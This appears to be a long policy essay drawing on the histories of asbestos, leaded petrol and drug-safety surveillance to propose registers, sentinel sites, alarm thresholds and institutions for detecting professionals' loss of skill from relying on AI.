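Since 1968 Britain has kept a register of deaths whose certificates mention mesothelioma. Peto, Matthews and colleagues (1995), in *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain*, used it to forecast male deaths. They found that death rates rose with age in much the same way in every generation, but from a different starting level. Men born between 1948 and 1953, for example, had 0.79 times the risk of men born in the previous five years, and the next group had 0.48 times. They assumed that younger generations would follow the same age pattern as older ones, then added up the expected deaths for each future year.

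Hodgson and colleagues made a new forecast ten years later. The table compares both forecasts with deaths recorded in the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

| Forecast | Yearly deaths at the peak | Expected peak | Actual yearly average, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995, main forecast | 2,700–3,300 men | About 2020 | 2,091 men |
| 1995, if better diagnosis explained much of the past rise | 1,300 men | About 2010 | 2,091 men |
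| 2005 | 1,950–2,450 men and women | 2011–2015 | 2,508 men and women |

The main forecast of 1995 was therefore at least 29% too high, and the alternative was 38% too low. *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain from 2002* (Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues, 2005) attributes this to a change in some later generations, whose death rates had stopped rising as steeply with age as before. One likely reason is that these men were still young when asbestos use fell, so they breathed in less of it later in their careers. The 2005 forecast used estimates of past exposure instead of assuming that death rates rise with age in the same way for every generation. It was more accurate, though slightly too low.

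Even the 1995 forecast was useful. Hansard (1995), the record of Britain's Parliament, gives 861 male deaths for 1991, and the forecast correctly warned that the number would keep rising for at least 15 years. But the forecast came too late to prevent most of those deaths. According to Hodgson and colleagues, exposure after 1980 had almost no effect on the size of the peak. They add that deaths up to 2001 revealed almost nothing about exposure in the previous 20 years, so a regulator who only counted deaths could not have known whether current controls were working.

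Measuring asbestos in people's lungs allowed researchers to predict mesothelioma deaths much earlier than waiting for death rates. They compared people born in successive periods and found that the amount of asbestos fell as mesothelioma rates fell. It kept falling among people too young for their death rates to be known, which is why the Health and Safety Executive is confident that deaths will continue to decline after 2030.

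### Lead: testing blood before anyone is ill

American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Within a few years, the additive had killed about a dozen of the workers who made it. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes a 1925 conference at which the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before anyone noticed. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to the additive's manufacturer, replied that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisonings. But 27 months was far too short for a poison that builds up in the body, and existing health statistics were not designed to detect it.

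A committee of experts then spent seven months studying 252 workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but insisted that research continue, because longer exposure might cause chronic disease. The government never did this research, and for the next 40 years the additive's manufacturer and General Motors paid for all the studies of it.

The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with men in the same plant whom he classed as unexposed. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and so could not be very harmful. His critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe later tested people in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them too, and took this as further evidence that lead in the body was normal.

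The US government issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in 1973. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting it as young officials. Health evidence was only part of the reason for removing lead. New cars already needed unleaded petrol because lead ruined their catalytic converters, but the health rule mattered for the millions of older cars.

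Blood tests showed that the policy of cutting lead in petrol was working. Kathryn Mahaffey, a government scientist, had asked for lead to be included in a national health survey, which showed blood lead levels falling in parallel with the amount of lead used in petrol between 1976 and 1980. Bridbord and Hanson say that analyses including these data helped prevent the rule from being reversed in the 1980s and helped justify removing lead from petrol completely. By 1999–2002, the share of young children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood had fallen by 98%, though cuts in lead from food and paint also contributed. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, found a similar association between lead in petrol and lead in blood in every country it examined.

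Falling lead exposure also revealed harm that researchers could not have found before. In the early 1970s, American officials worried about blood lead levels above 40 micrograms per deciliter. They now intervene at 3.5, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, which also reports that 99.8% of young American children had levels above 5 in the late 1970s. Researchers had so few lightly exposed children for comparison that even damage from fairly low doses looked normal.

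### Drug safety: good at finding rare, sudden effects

Drug regulators have to find harms that clinical trials were too small or too short to reveal. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe limb defects in about 10,000 babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Governments responded by asking doctors to report suspected side effects, as Britain did in 1964 with its Yellow Card scheme.

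Like near-miss reports in aviation, these reports can't show how common a problem is. Regulators therefore check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. This method is called disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

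The proportional reporting ratio is:

(30 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

Liver failure makes up three times as large a share of reports for the new drug as for the others. Under a common rule that Stephen Evans and colleagues proposed in 2001, regulators look more closely if there are at least three reports, the ratio of the two shares is at least 2 and chance is an unlikely explanation. A ratio of 3 doesn't mean that the drug triples the risk, because publicity alone could have increased the reports.

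The method works best for reactions that are rare and sudden. Suppose a million people take a drug, and a rare skin reaction that would normally affect 10 of them a year affects 100. Doctors will notice, because most have never seen it before. Suppose another drug raises the number of heart attacks in a million users from 10,000 to 11,000. This drug harms about 11 times as many people as the first, but doctors are less likely to notice because each heart attack looks like any other.

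The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among older people, so a doctor had little reason to blame the pill. The decisive evidence came from randomised trials, and the manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after five years on the market. David Graham and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

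Delayed side effects are harder to recognise, but less so when the disease is very rare. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues studied eight young women with a vaginal cancer almost unknown at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken the hormone diethylstilbestrol while pregnant with them, but none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had.

The slow-onset harms of AI are more like the heart attacks. Radiologists have always missed some tumours, so a miss caused by lost skill looks like any other. Disproportionality analysis has a further weakness here because it compares one product with the rest. If every AI system for reading scans weakens radiologists' skill equally, missed tumours will make up the same share of reports about each system, and every ratio will be 1. Voluntary reports could show that one AI system is worse than its competitors, but they would probably not reveal a harm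 that all the systems share.

### Exposure records and early changes

If reports of harm come too late or look too ordinary, regulators have to measure something that appears earlier. German and colleagues suggest dividing heart disease into stages that surveillance can track separately. The loss of the skill to check AI output can be divided into stages too.

| Stage | Heart disease | Loss of checking skill |
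|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | Tobacco policy, social norms | Employers' rules on when staff use AI |
| Exposure | Smoking, diet, stress | Share of work that people hand over |
| Before symptoms | High cholesterol | Worse performance with the AI off |
| Early disease | Abnormal stress test | Fewer planted errors caught |
| Late disease | Angina, heart attack | More AI errors reach patients or clients |

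Nobody has shown that people pass through the stages in the last column in this order. Researchers could measure lead and asbestos in people's bodies, but measuring exposure to AI requires records of who used which AI systems.

The South African researchers who linked mesothelioma to asbestos had to tour the mining areas and ask families where the dead had worked. Britain tracked radiation exposure better because nuclear employers measured workers' doses as exposure occurred, and since 1976 a national registry has linked those doses to later cancers and deaths.

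An exposure register for AI could work similarly. An entry might record that a radiologist qualified in 2026 and used a particular system from March 2027 to June 2028, that the system marked the scans before she looked at them, and that she read 5% of her cases without it. Hospitals already have most of this information in their software, but they may delete it or lose it when they change supplier. The register would need to keep it for 20 or 30 years, with names replaced by codes.

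### Cohorts that include the people who leave

A register is most useful if somebody also follows the people in it. In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked British doctors about their smoking. About 40,000 replied, and researchers followed the men for 50 years. The medical register made them easy to trace, and professional registers could do the same for accountants, lawyers or radiologists. If a professional body tracked how long new entrants take to become competent, it could link that study to the AI register.

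The study must also follow people who leave. Lucy Deane noticed in 1898 that every unhealthy trade had some old workers who seemed to thrive in it. Gee, who visited asbestos factories in the 1980s as a union adviser, heard people cite the healthy pensioners at the annual party as proof of safety, but this evidence left out the workers who had died. Similarly, if trainees who never learned to work unaided give up the profession, testing only those who remain will make the loss of skill look smaller than it is. The loss could also look larger than it is if the most skilled people leave because they dislike supervising AI.

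### Sentinel hospitals and firms

Collecting detailed data everywhere would be expensive, so health authorities often rely on sentinel sites, a few places that report more fully than the rest. Since the 1960s, for example, a network of English general practices has reported cases of flu-like illness every week.

Thirty sentinel hospitals could keep detailed AI records and run AI-off sampling and seeded-error tests every year. A regulator should choose the hospitals, including large and small ones and early and late adopters, because volunteers would probably be hospitals that were already confident in their staff.

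The monitoring itself could also make sentinel hospitals unrepresentative. Doctors who regularly work without AI get practice that their colleagues elsewhere don't, so their skills may last longer. To detect this, the regulator could test some other hospitals only once every five years and compare the results.

### Keeping the monitors independent

Companies' control of the evidence was a problem with both asbestos and lead. When Doll found in 1955 that long-serving asbestos workers had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, the directors of the company that had commissioned the study tried to suppress it. In the 1970s, the American government set aside an expert report on lead, partly because several contributors had ties to the industry.

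AI suppliers and the employers that use their systems hold most of the relevant data, and both benefit if nobody finds a loss of skill. An independent body should therefore hold the register and publish results without needing anyone's permission. Suppliers could help pay for it through a compulsory levy, if they had no say in what it studied. Professional bodies have a conflict of interest too, since evidence of deskilling would help them argue against replacing their members. They are well placed to design the tests, but somebody else should analyse the results.

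Independence also needs to last. Gee and Greenberg observe that long-term monitoring rarely meets anyone's short-term needs, so it requires its own institutions. An AI register set up in 2027 may produce its first clear result only after three or four changes of government.

### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

**There is no agreed case definition for skill loss caused by AI.** A pathologist can identify mesothelioma under a microscope, but nobody can look at a missed contract clause and tell whether AI weakened the lawyer's skill, so a definition would have to apply to groups rather than individuals. German and colleagues note that case definitions can have levels of certainty. A professional body could call a loss of skill "suspected" if a group's unaided results fell two years running, "probable" if the fall remained after adjusting for harder cases, and "confirmed" if the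 heaviest users of AI lost the most skill and recovered it with practice.

There may soon be no group unexposed to AI, so researchers could easily repeat Kehoe's mistake. If researchers in 2035 compare radiologists who use AI for all their scans with colleagues who use it for half, both groups may have lost skill, and the difference between them could look small. Researchers learned what low doses of lead do only because exposure fell, but exposure to AI is more likely to rise. This makes it more urgent to measure unaided skill before a profession adopts AI.

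AI systems change within months, whereas an asbestos fibre from 1980 is much the same as one from 1950. By the time a study of an AI system from 2026 is finished, the supplier can say, sometimes correctly, that the product no longer exists and the new one is better. This is a faster form of the latency lacuna. A register should therefore record what people still do for themselves as well as which version they used, because the effect of reading only 5% of scans unaided probably changes more slowly than the software does.

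**Removing an AI system can also remove its benefits.** Regulators could remove lead from petrol because engines could run without it, and most uses of asbestos had substitutes by the 1970s. Taking away an AI system that finds more cancers would harm patients now to protect doctors' own detection skills, which patients might need later. Drug treatment is a better comparison, because doctors accept some side effects and adjust the dose. For AI, a similar adjustment could be to have people practise more without it. Monitoring would also have to count the errors that AI prevents, or it would record only the harms.

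### Warnings that nobody acted on, and false alarms

Better surveillance would not have been enough for asbestos or lead, since people in authority received clear warnings and did little. Gee and Greenberg's account of asbestos is in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), for which experts dated the first warnings about various hazards and traced how people used them. Needleman and Gee's account of lead is in the second volume (2013). According to the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb, people in most of the second volume's historical cases ignored or sidelined warnings until the damage was inevitable, but five cases show the benefits of responding quickly.

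Gee and Greenberg cite a study for Greenpeace which estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have avoided about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. By 1965 most experts already accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

These histories can make early action look easier than it is, because they mostly cover hazards already known to be real, and in hindsight it is obvious which warnings deserved attention. An inspector in 1898 would also have heard about dangers that came to nothing. Judging how often early warnings are right requires studying the wrong ones too.

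For the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and concluded that only four really were. One was the American swine flu scare of 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

This is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but it doesn't mean that only 4 in 88 warnings are wrong. In some of the other cases the risk was still uncertain, and in others regulators had never acted. The list also came from disputes prominent enough to be written about, so it would miss a warning that a regulator quietly investigated and dropped. AI regulators could collect better evidence by recording every warning they receive, how they respond and whether it later proves correct.

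## When should a signal lead to action?

A regulator who monitors many occupations should expect most alarms to be false, even with a fairly accurate indicator, because only a few of the occupations are likely to be losing expertise at any one time.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose 10 of 200 occupations are really losing expertise. An indicator flags 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 190. The regulator gets 8 true alarms and 19 false ones, so an alarm is right only about 30% of the time.

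A second indicator of the same quality would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. Then 64% of the real cases would be flagged by both indicators (0.8 × 0.8), but only 1% of the others (0.1 × 0.1).

| Regulator acts if | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given indicator flags an occupation | 8 | 19 | 30% | 2 |
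| Both indicators flag it | 6.4 | 1.9 | 77% | 3.6 |
| Either indicator flags it | 9.6 | 36.1 | 21% | 0.4 |

These shares depend on how common the problem is, which nobody knows. If 40 of the 200 occupations were losing expertise, a single indicator would give 32 true alarms and 16 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms would be right.

The two indicators are not independent in a recession, because junior hiring and apprenticeship places both fall. Suppose both fall sharply in 40 occupations that are not losing expertise. Even if the indicators also flag all 10 occupations that are, only 10 of the 50 alarms (20%) are true, which is a lower share than one indicator gives in a normal year.

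The regulator can't ignore alarms during a recession, because that may be when firms automate most. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of a recession. It would be better to pair a hiring count with a test of unaided skill, since a recession has little direct effect on whether a radiologist can spot a tumour.

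### Matching the response to the evidence

According to GovAI, governments that overreact to job losses could waste resources, and those that prepare too little could leave workers without support. There are also risks in doing too much or too little about lost expertise. As a simple rule, a response to either problem is worthwhile if the probability that the problem is real, multiplied by the benefit of responding to a real problem, exceeds the cost of the response.

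The table applies this rule to one occupation, with invented figures. Each step adds to the one before.

| Step | Extra cost | Extra benefit if the loss is real | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the occupation | $1 million | $10 million | 10% |
| Support training places | $20 million | $40 million | 50% |
| Impose binding duties on employers | $45 million | $50 million | 90% |

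A single alarm has a 30% chance of being right, which is enough to justify an audit. The auditors could ask employers what trainees now do, check whether people are entering the occupation by another route, and test a sample of staff. When two alarms agree, the chance that they are right rises to 77%, which justifies paying for training places. Neither is enough to justify binding duties, such as compulsory practice without AI.

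Before a regulator imposes binding duties, somebody has to measure a loss of competence. Suppose the regulator tests unaided skill in the occupations that both indicators flagged, and the test is as accurate as the indicators and independent of them. About 5.1 of the 6.4 real cases and 0.2 of the 1.9 false ones would fail, so 96% of the occupations that failed would be real cases.

The threshold for action is lower when harm takes longer to reverse. If experts take ten years to train, their number keeps falling for a decade after intake recovers, so early support prevents much more harm. If this raised the benefit of training support from $40 million to $100 million, the threshold would fall from 50% to 20% and a single alarm would be enough. If people can learn the occupation in a year, the regulator can wait for the second signal.

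Anthropic has proposed a policy framework for AI's effects on American workers, with tiers based on the level of disruption. Only the highest tier addresses what to do if the link between work and income breaks. A similar framework for loss of expertise would need different evidence at each tier, because a profession can lose expertise while everyone in it still has a job.

### Automatic triggers

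A trigger fixed in advance makes it harder for an authority to explain a warning away, as British officials did for decades with asbestos. The best-known example in economics is the Sahm rule, which Claudia Sahm created in 2019 so that governments would know when to start stimulus spending. It signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months.

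The Sahm rule has a good record. In all nine American recessions since 1960, it gave a signal by the fourth month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024). It gave a false alarm in November 1976. It also gave a signal in July 2024, although the economy had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in the previous quarter. Sahm herself thought that immigration and swings in the number of people looking for work might have distorted the unemployment rate (Fortune, 2024). The rule is based on a pattern from a few recessions, with no theory behind it, and a trigger for lost expertise would start without a theory or a past pattern.

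In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats published a draft bill that would extend unemployment benefits during downturns (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). Benefits could last 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5%, but the bill may have little chance in a Republican-controlled committee (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026).

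The draft builds on a 2025 bill, which the Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) describes. Under that bill, unemployed people in a state would get 13 extra weeks of benefits if any one of these conditions held:

- Average unemployment over three months, in the state or the country, was at least 5.5%.
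- The national average had risen by at least half a point from its lowest level in the preceding 12 months, which is almost exactly the Sahm rule.
- At least 5% of the labour force was receiving unemployment benefits.

The bill would add more weeks of benefits at 6.5%, 7.5% and 8.5% unemployment. Because meeting any one condition is enough, it would miss few downturns but raise more false alarms. That is reasonable for unemployment benefits, since a false alarm only gives more weeks of support to people who are already out of work, but it would be a bad design for binding duties on employers.

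The third condition may be the least reliable. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims did not rise with unemployment in 2026. Graduates looking for a first job, the group that matters most for future expertise, usually can't claim these benefits.

A trigger also needs a rule for when the response should end. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* would end extra benefits only when unemployment has fallen and a larger share of adults of prime working age have jobs. Training support should be similarly hard to end, because one year of good intake can't make up for several years of low intake.

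None of these triggers would detect a loss of expertise. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so raising the unemployment rate by half a point takes about 850,000 more unemployed people. If none of the roughly 40,000 people who graduate from American law schools each year found work, the rate would rise by only about 0.02 points. In practice, most would find other jobs and not be counted as unemployed. The rate would also miss a lawyer who still has her job but can no longer check a contract without AI. According to Roll Call, Ken Clark, who runs the workforce group EmployIndy, told senators that the greatest long-term risk is disruption of the career pathways through which people gain experience, not widespread unemployment.

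Using more labour-market statistics wouldn't solve this. Employ America, a research group, compared unemployment, job openings and employment across past recessions and found that no single measure or pair of measures reliably turns first. Detecting recessions, even perfectly, is also a different task from detecting slow-onset harms from AI.

A better trigger would compare each occupation's entrants with its expected retirements. For example, if entrants stayed below 85% of retirements for two years, the professional body would have six months to publish an audit. In the imaginary occupation whose intake fell by 20%, this trigger would go off in year 2, more than 15 years before the number of experts had fallen by 5%. The trigger should start only the audit automatically, and people who have read the results should decide on any more expensive response.

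### Gaming the indicators

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Employers could game most of the indicators for lost expertise:

- **Apprentices in name only.** If apprentices bring a subsidy, firms can relabel other staff as apprentices. After Britain introduced a levy in 2017 that large employers in England could recover mainly by spending on apprenticeships, many enrolled existing staff, including managers.
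- **Overrides to meet a quota.** A hospital might require reviewers to change 3% of AI outputs. A reviewer who finds 10 errors in 1,000 outputs then has to change 20 correct ones, and may make some of them wrong.
- **Relabelled jobs.** A bank could meet a target for junior hiring by giving the title "graduate analyst" to people with three years' experience.

Incentives can also push the same figure in opposite directions. In the first year that New York's layoff notices included an AI checkbox, no employer ticked it. OnLabor argues that people who lose jobs to AI should get benefits at least as generous as those for people displaced by trade. Wyden's draft would give people displaced by technology up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. If that support depended on the checkbox, employers could tick it to help departing staff, whatever the reason for the layoffs. The count of AI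 layoffs could then jump even if AI's effect on jobs hadn't changed.

Random audits are the most direct defence. If inspectors interview 5% of apprentices, chosen at random, they have a 64% chance of interviewing at least one of the fake apprentices at a firm that has 20. Using several measures also helps, because faking them all is harder. A firm can inflate its apprentice numbers this year, but it will have trouble producing qualified people who pass an independent exam three years later.

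Regulators can also use data that employers provide for other purposes, such as tax records. Employers are unlikely to misreport an employee's age to the tax office just to improve a statistic about junior hiring, though some might if a large subsidy depended on it. Regulators can reduce this temptation by basing decisions on totals for the whole occupation, which a single firm can hardly change.

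### Who should be responsible?

No existing type of authority has all the necessary powers.

| Authority | What it can do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour ministry | Collect employment data and pay for training | Can't judge professional skill, and ministers may dislike bad news |
| Professional licensing body | Set exams and require supervised practice | Members may gain from restricting entry |
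| Sector safety regulator | Require drills, minimum staffing and regular tests | Covers only its own sector |
| AI regulator | Demand performance data from AI suppliers | Usually has no say in how employers train people |

Licensing bodies know most about the skills in their professions, but they may be slow to report a shortage of experts because it can raise their members' pay. They may also use their powers to keep competitors out. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from competition law.

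Sector safety regulators are best placed to impose duties, because they already inspect the organisations and can weigh lost skill against other dangers. They are also used to requiring drills for events that may never happen. But Lovett considers software engineering and financial analysis among the professions most at risk, and most of that work requires no licence. For these occupations, the labour ministry would have to take responsibility by default, though it could do little beyond publishing figures and paying for training.

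The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes that a small group of independent experts analyse linked data on AI use and employment and report regularly to the Labor Department, Congress and the public. This would reduce conflicts of interest, but officials could easily ignore the reports. The law should therefore name one authority for each occupation that must respond publicly to the reports within a fixed time, even if only to explain why it is doing nothing.

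### Acting without waiting for a signal

Some people think this process would take too long. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, who helped build internet platforms and "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did". He supports the bill because it would protect workers before the disruption, at the industry's expense. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, is looking for "no-regrets" actions that would be worthwhile whatever happens.

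That argument is stronger for income support than for protecting skills. Unemployment benefits cost little when few people are unemployed, but compulsory practice without AI takes time every week, even in professions that would have kept their expertise anyway.

Suppose each of the 200 occupations produces $1 billion a year, and people get 20% less done on a day without AI. Park and colleagues propose that people do 20% of their tasks without AI, or about one day a week. This would cost 4% of output, which is $8 billion a year, or $800 million for each of the 10 occupations that needed protection. Half a day a month without AI would cost about $1 billion a year, or $100 million for each of the 10. Auditing the 27 occupations that a single indicator flagged would cost $27 million but miss two real cases.

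Practicing without AI will also mean losing more output as AI improves. If someone produces five times as much with AI, a day without it loses 80% of that day's output, and one such day in a five-day week loses 16% of the week's output. In medicine, some patients will also do worse than they would have with the AI's help.

Requiring the same amount of practice in every profession would waste much of this money. Park and colleagues' estimates imply that endoscopists forget about 40 times as fast as pilots, at 2% a week compared with 0.2% a month. Each rate comes from a single study, and the endoscopists may not have lost any skill, so the exact ratio means little. But skills probably do fade at different speeds, so a uniform requirement would demand too much practice from some people and too little from others.

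Requiring people to practise working without AI before any warning signal appears makes most sense where the AI system can fail suddenly, a person must take over within minutes, and the practice endangers no one. Pilots, nuclear operators and some emergency doctors work under these conditions, and many already train on simulators. A lawyer reviewing contracts usually has time to ask a colleague, so regulators could wait for a signal before requiring practice, provided they have already measured how well lawyers work without AI.

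Any duty imposed in advance should expire after a few years unless the regulator renews it. Otherwise a profession could still be practising a skill in 2045 that nobody has needed since 2030. To renew the duty, the regulator should have to show that people still need to take over from the AI system, and that those who practise do it better than those who don't.
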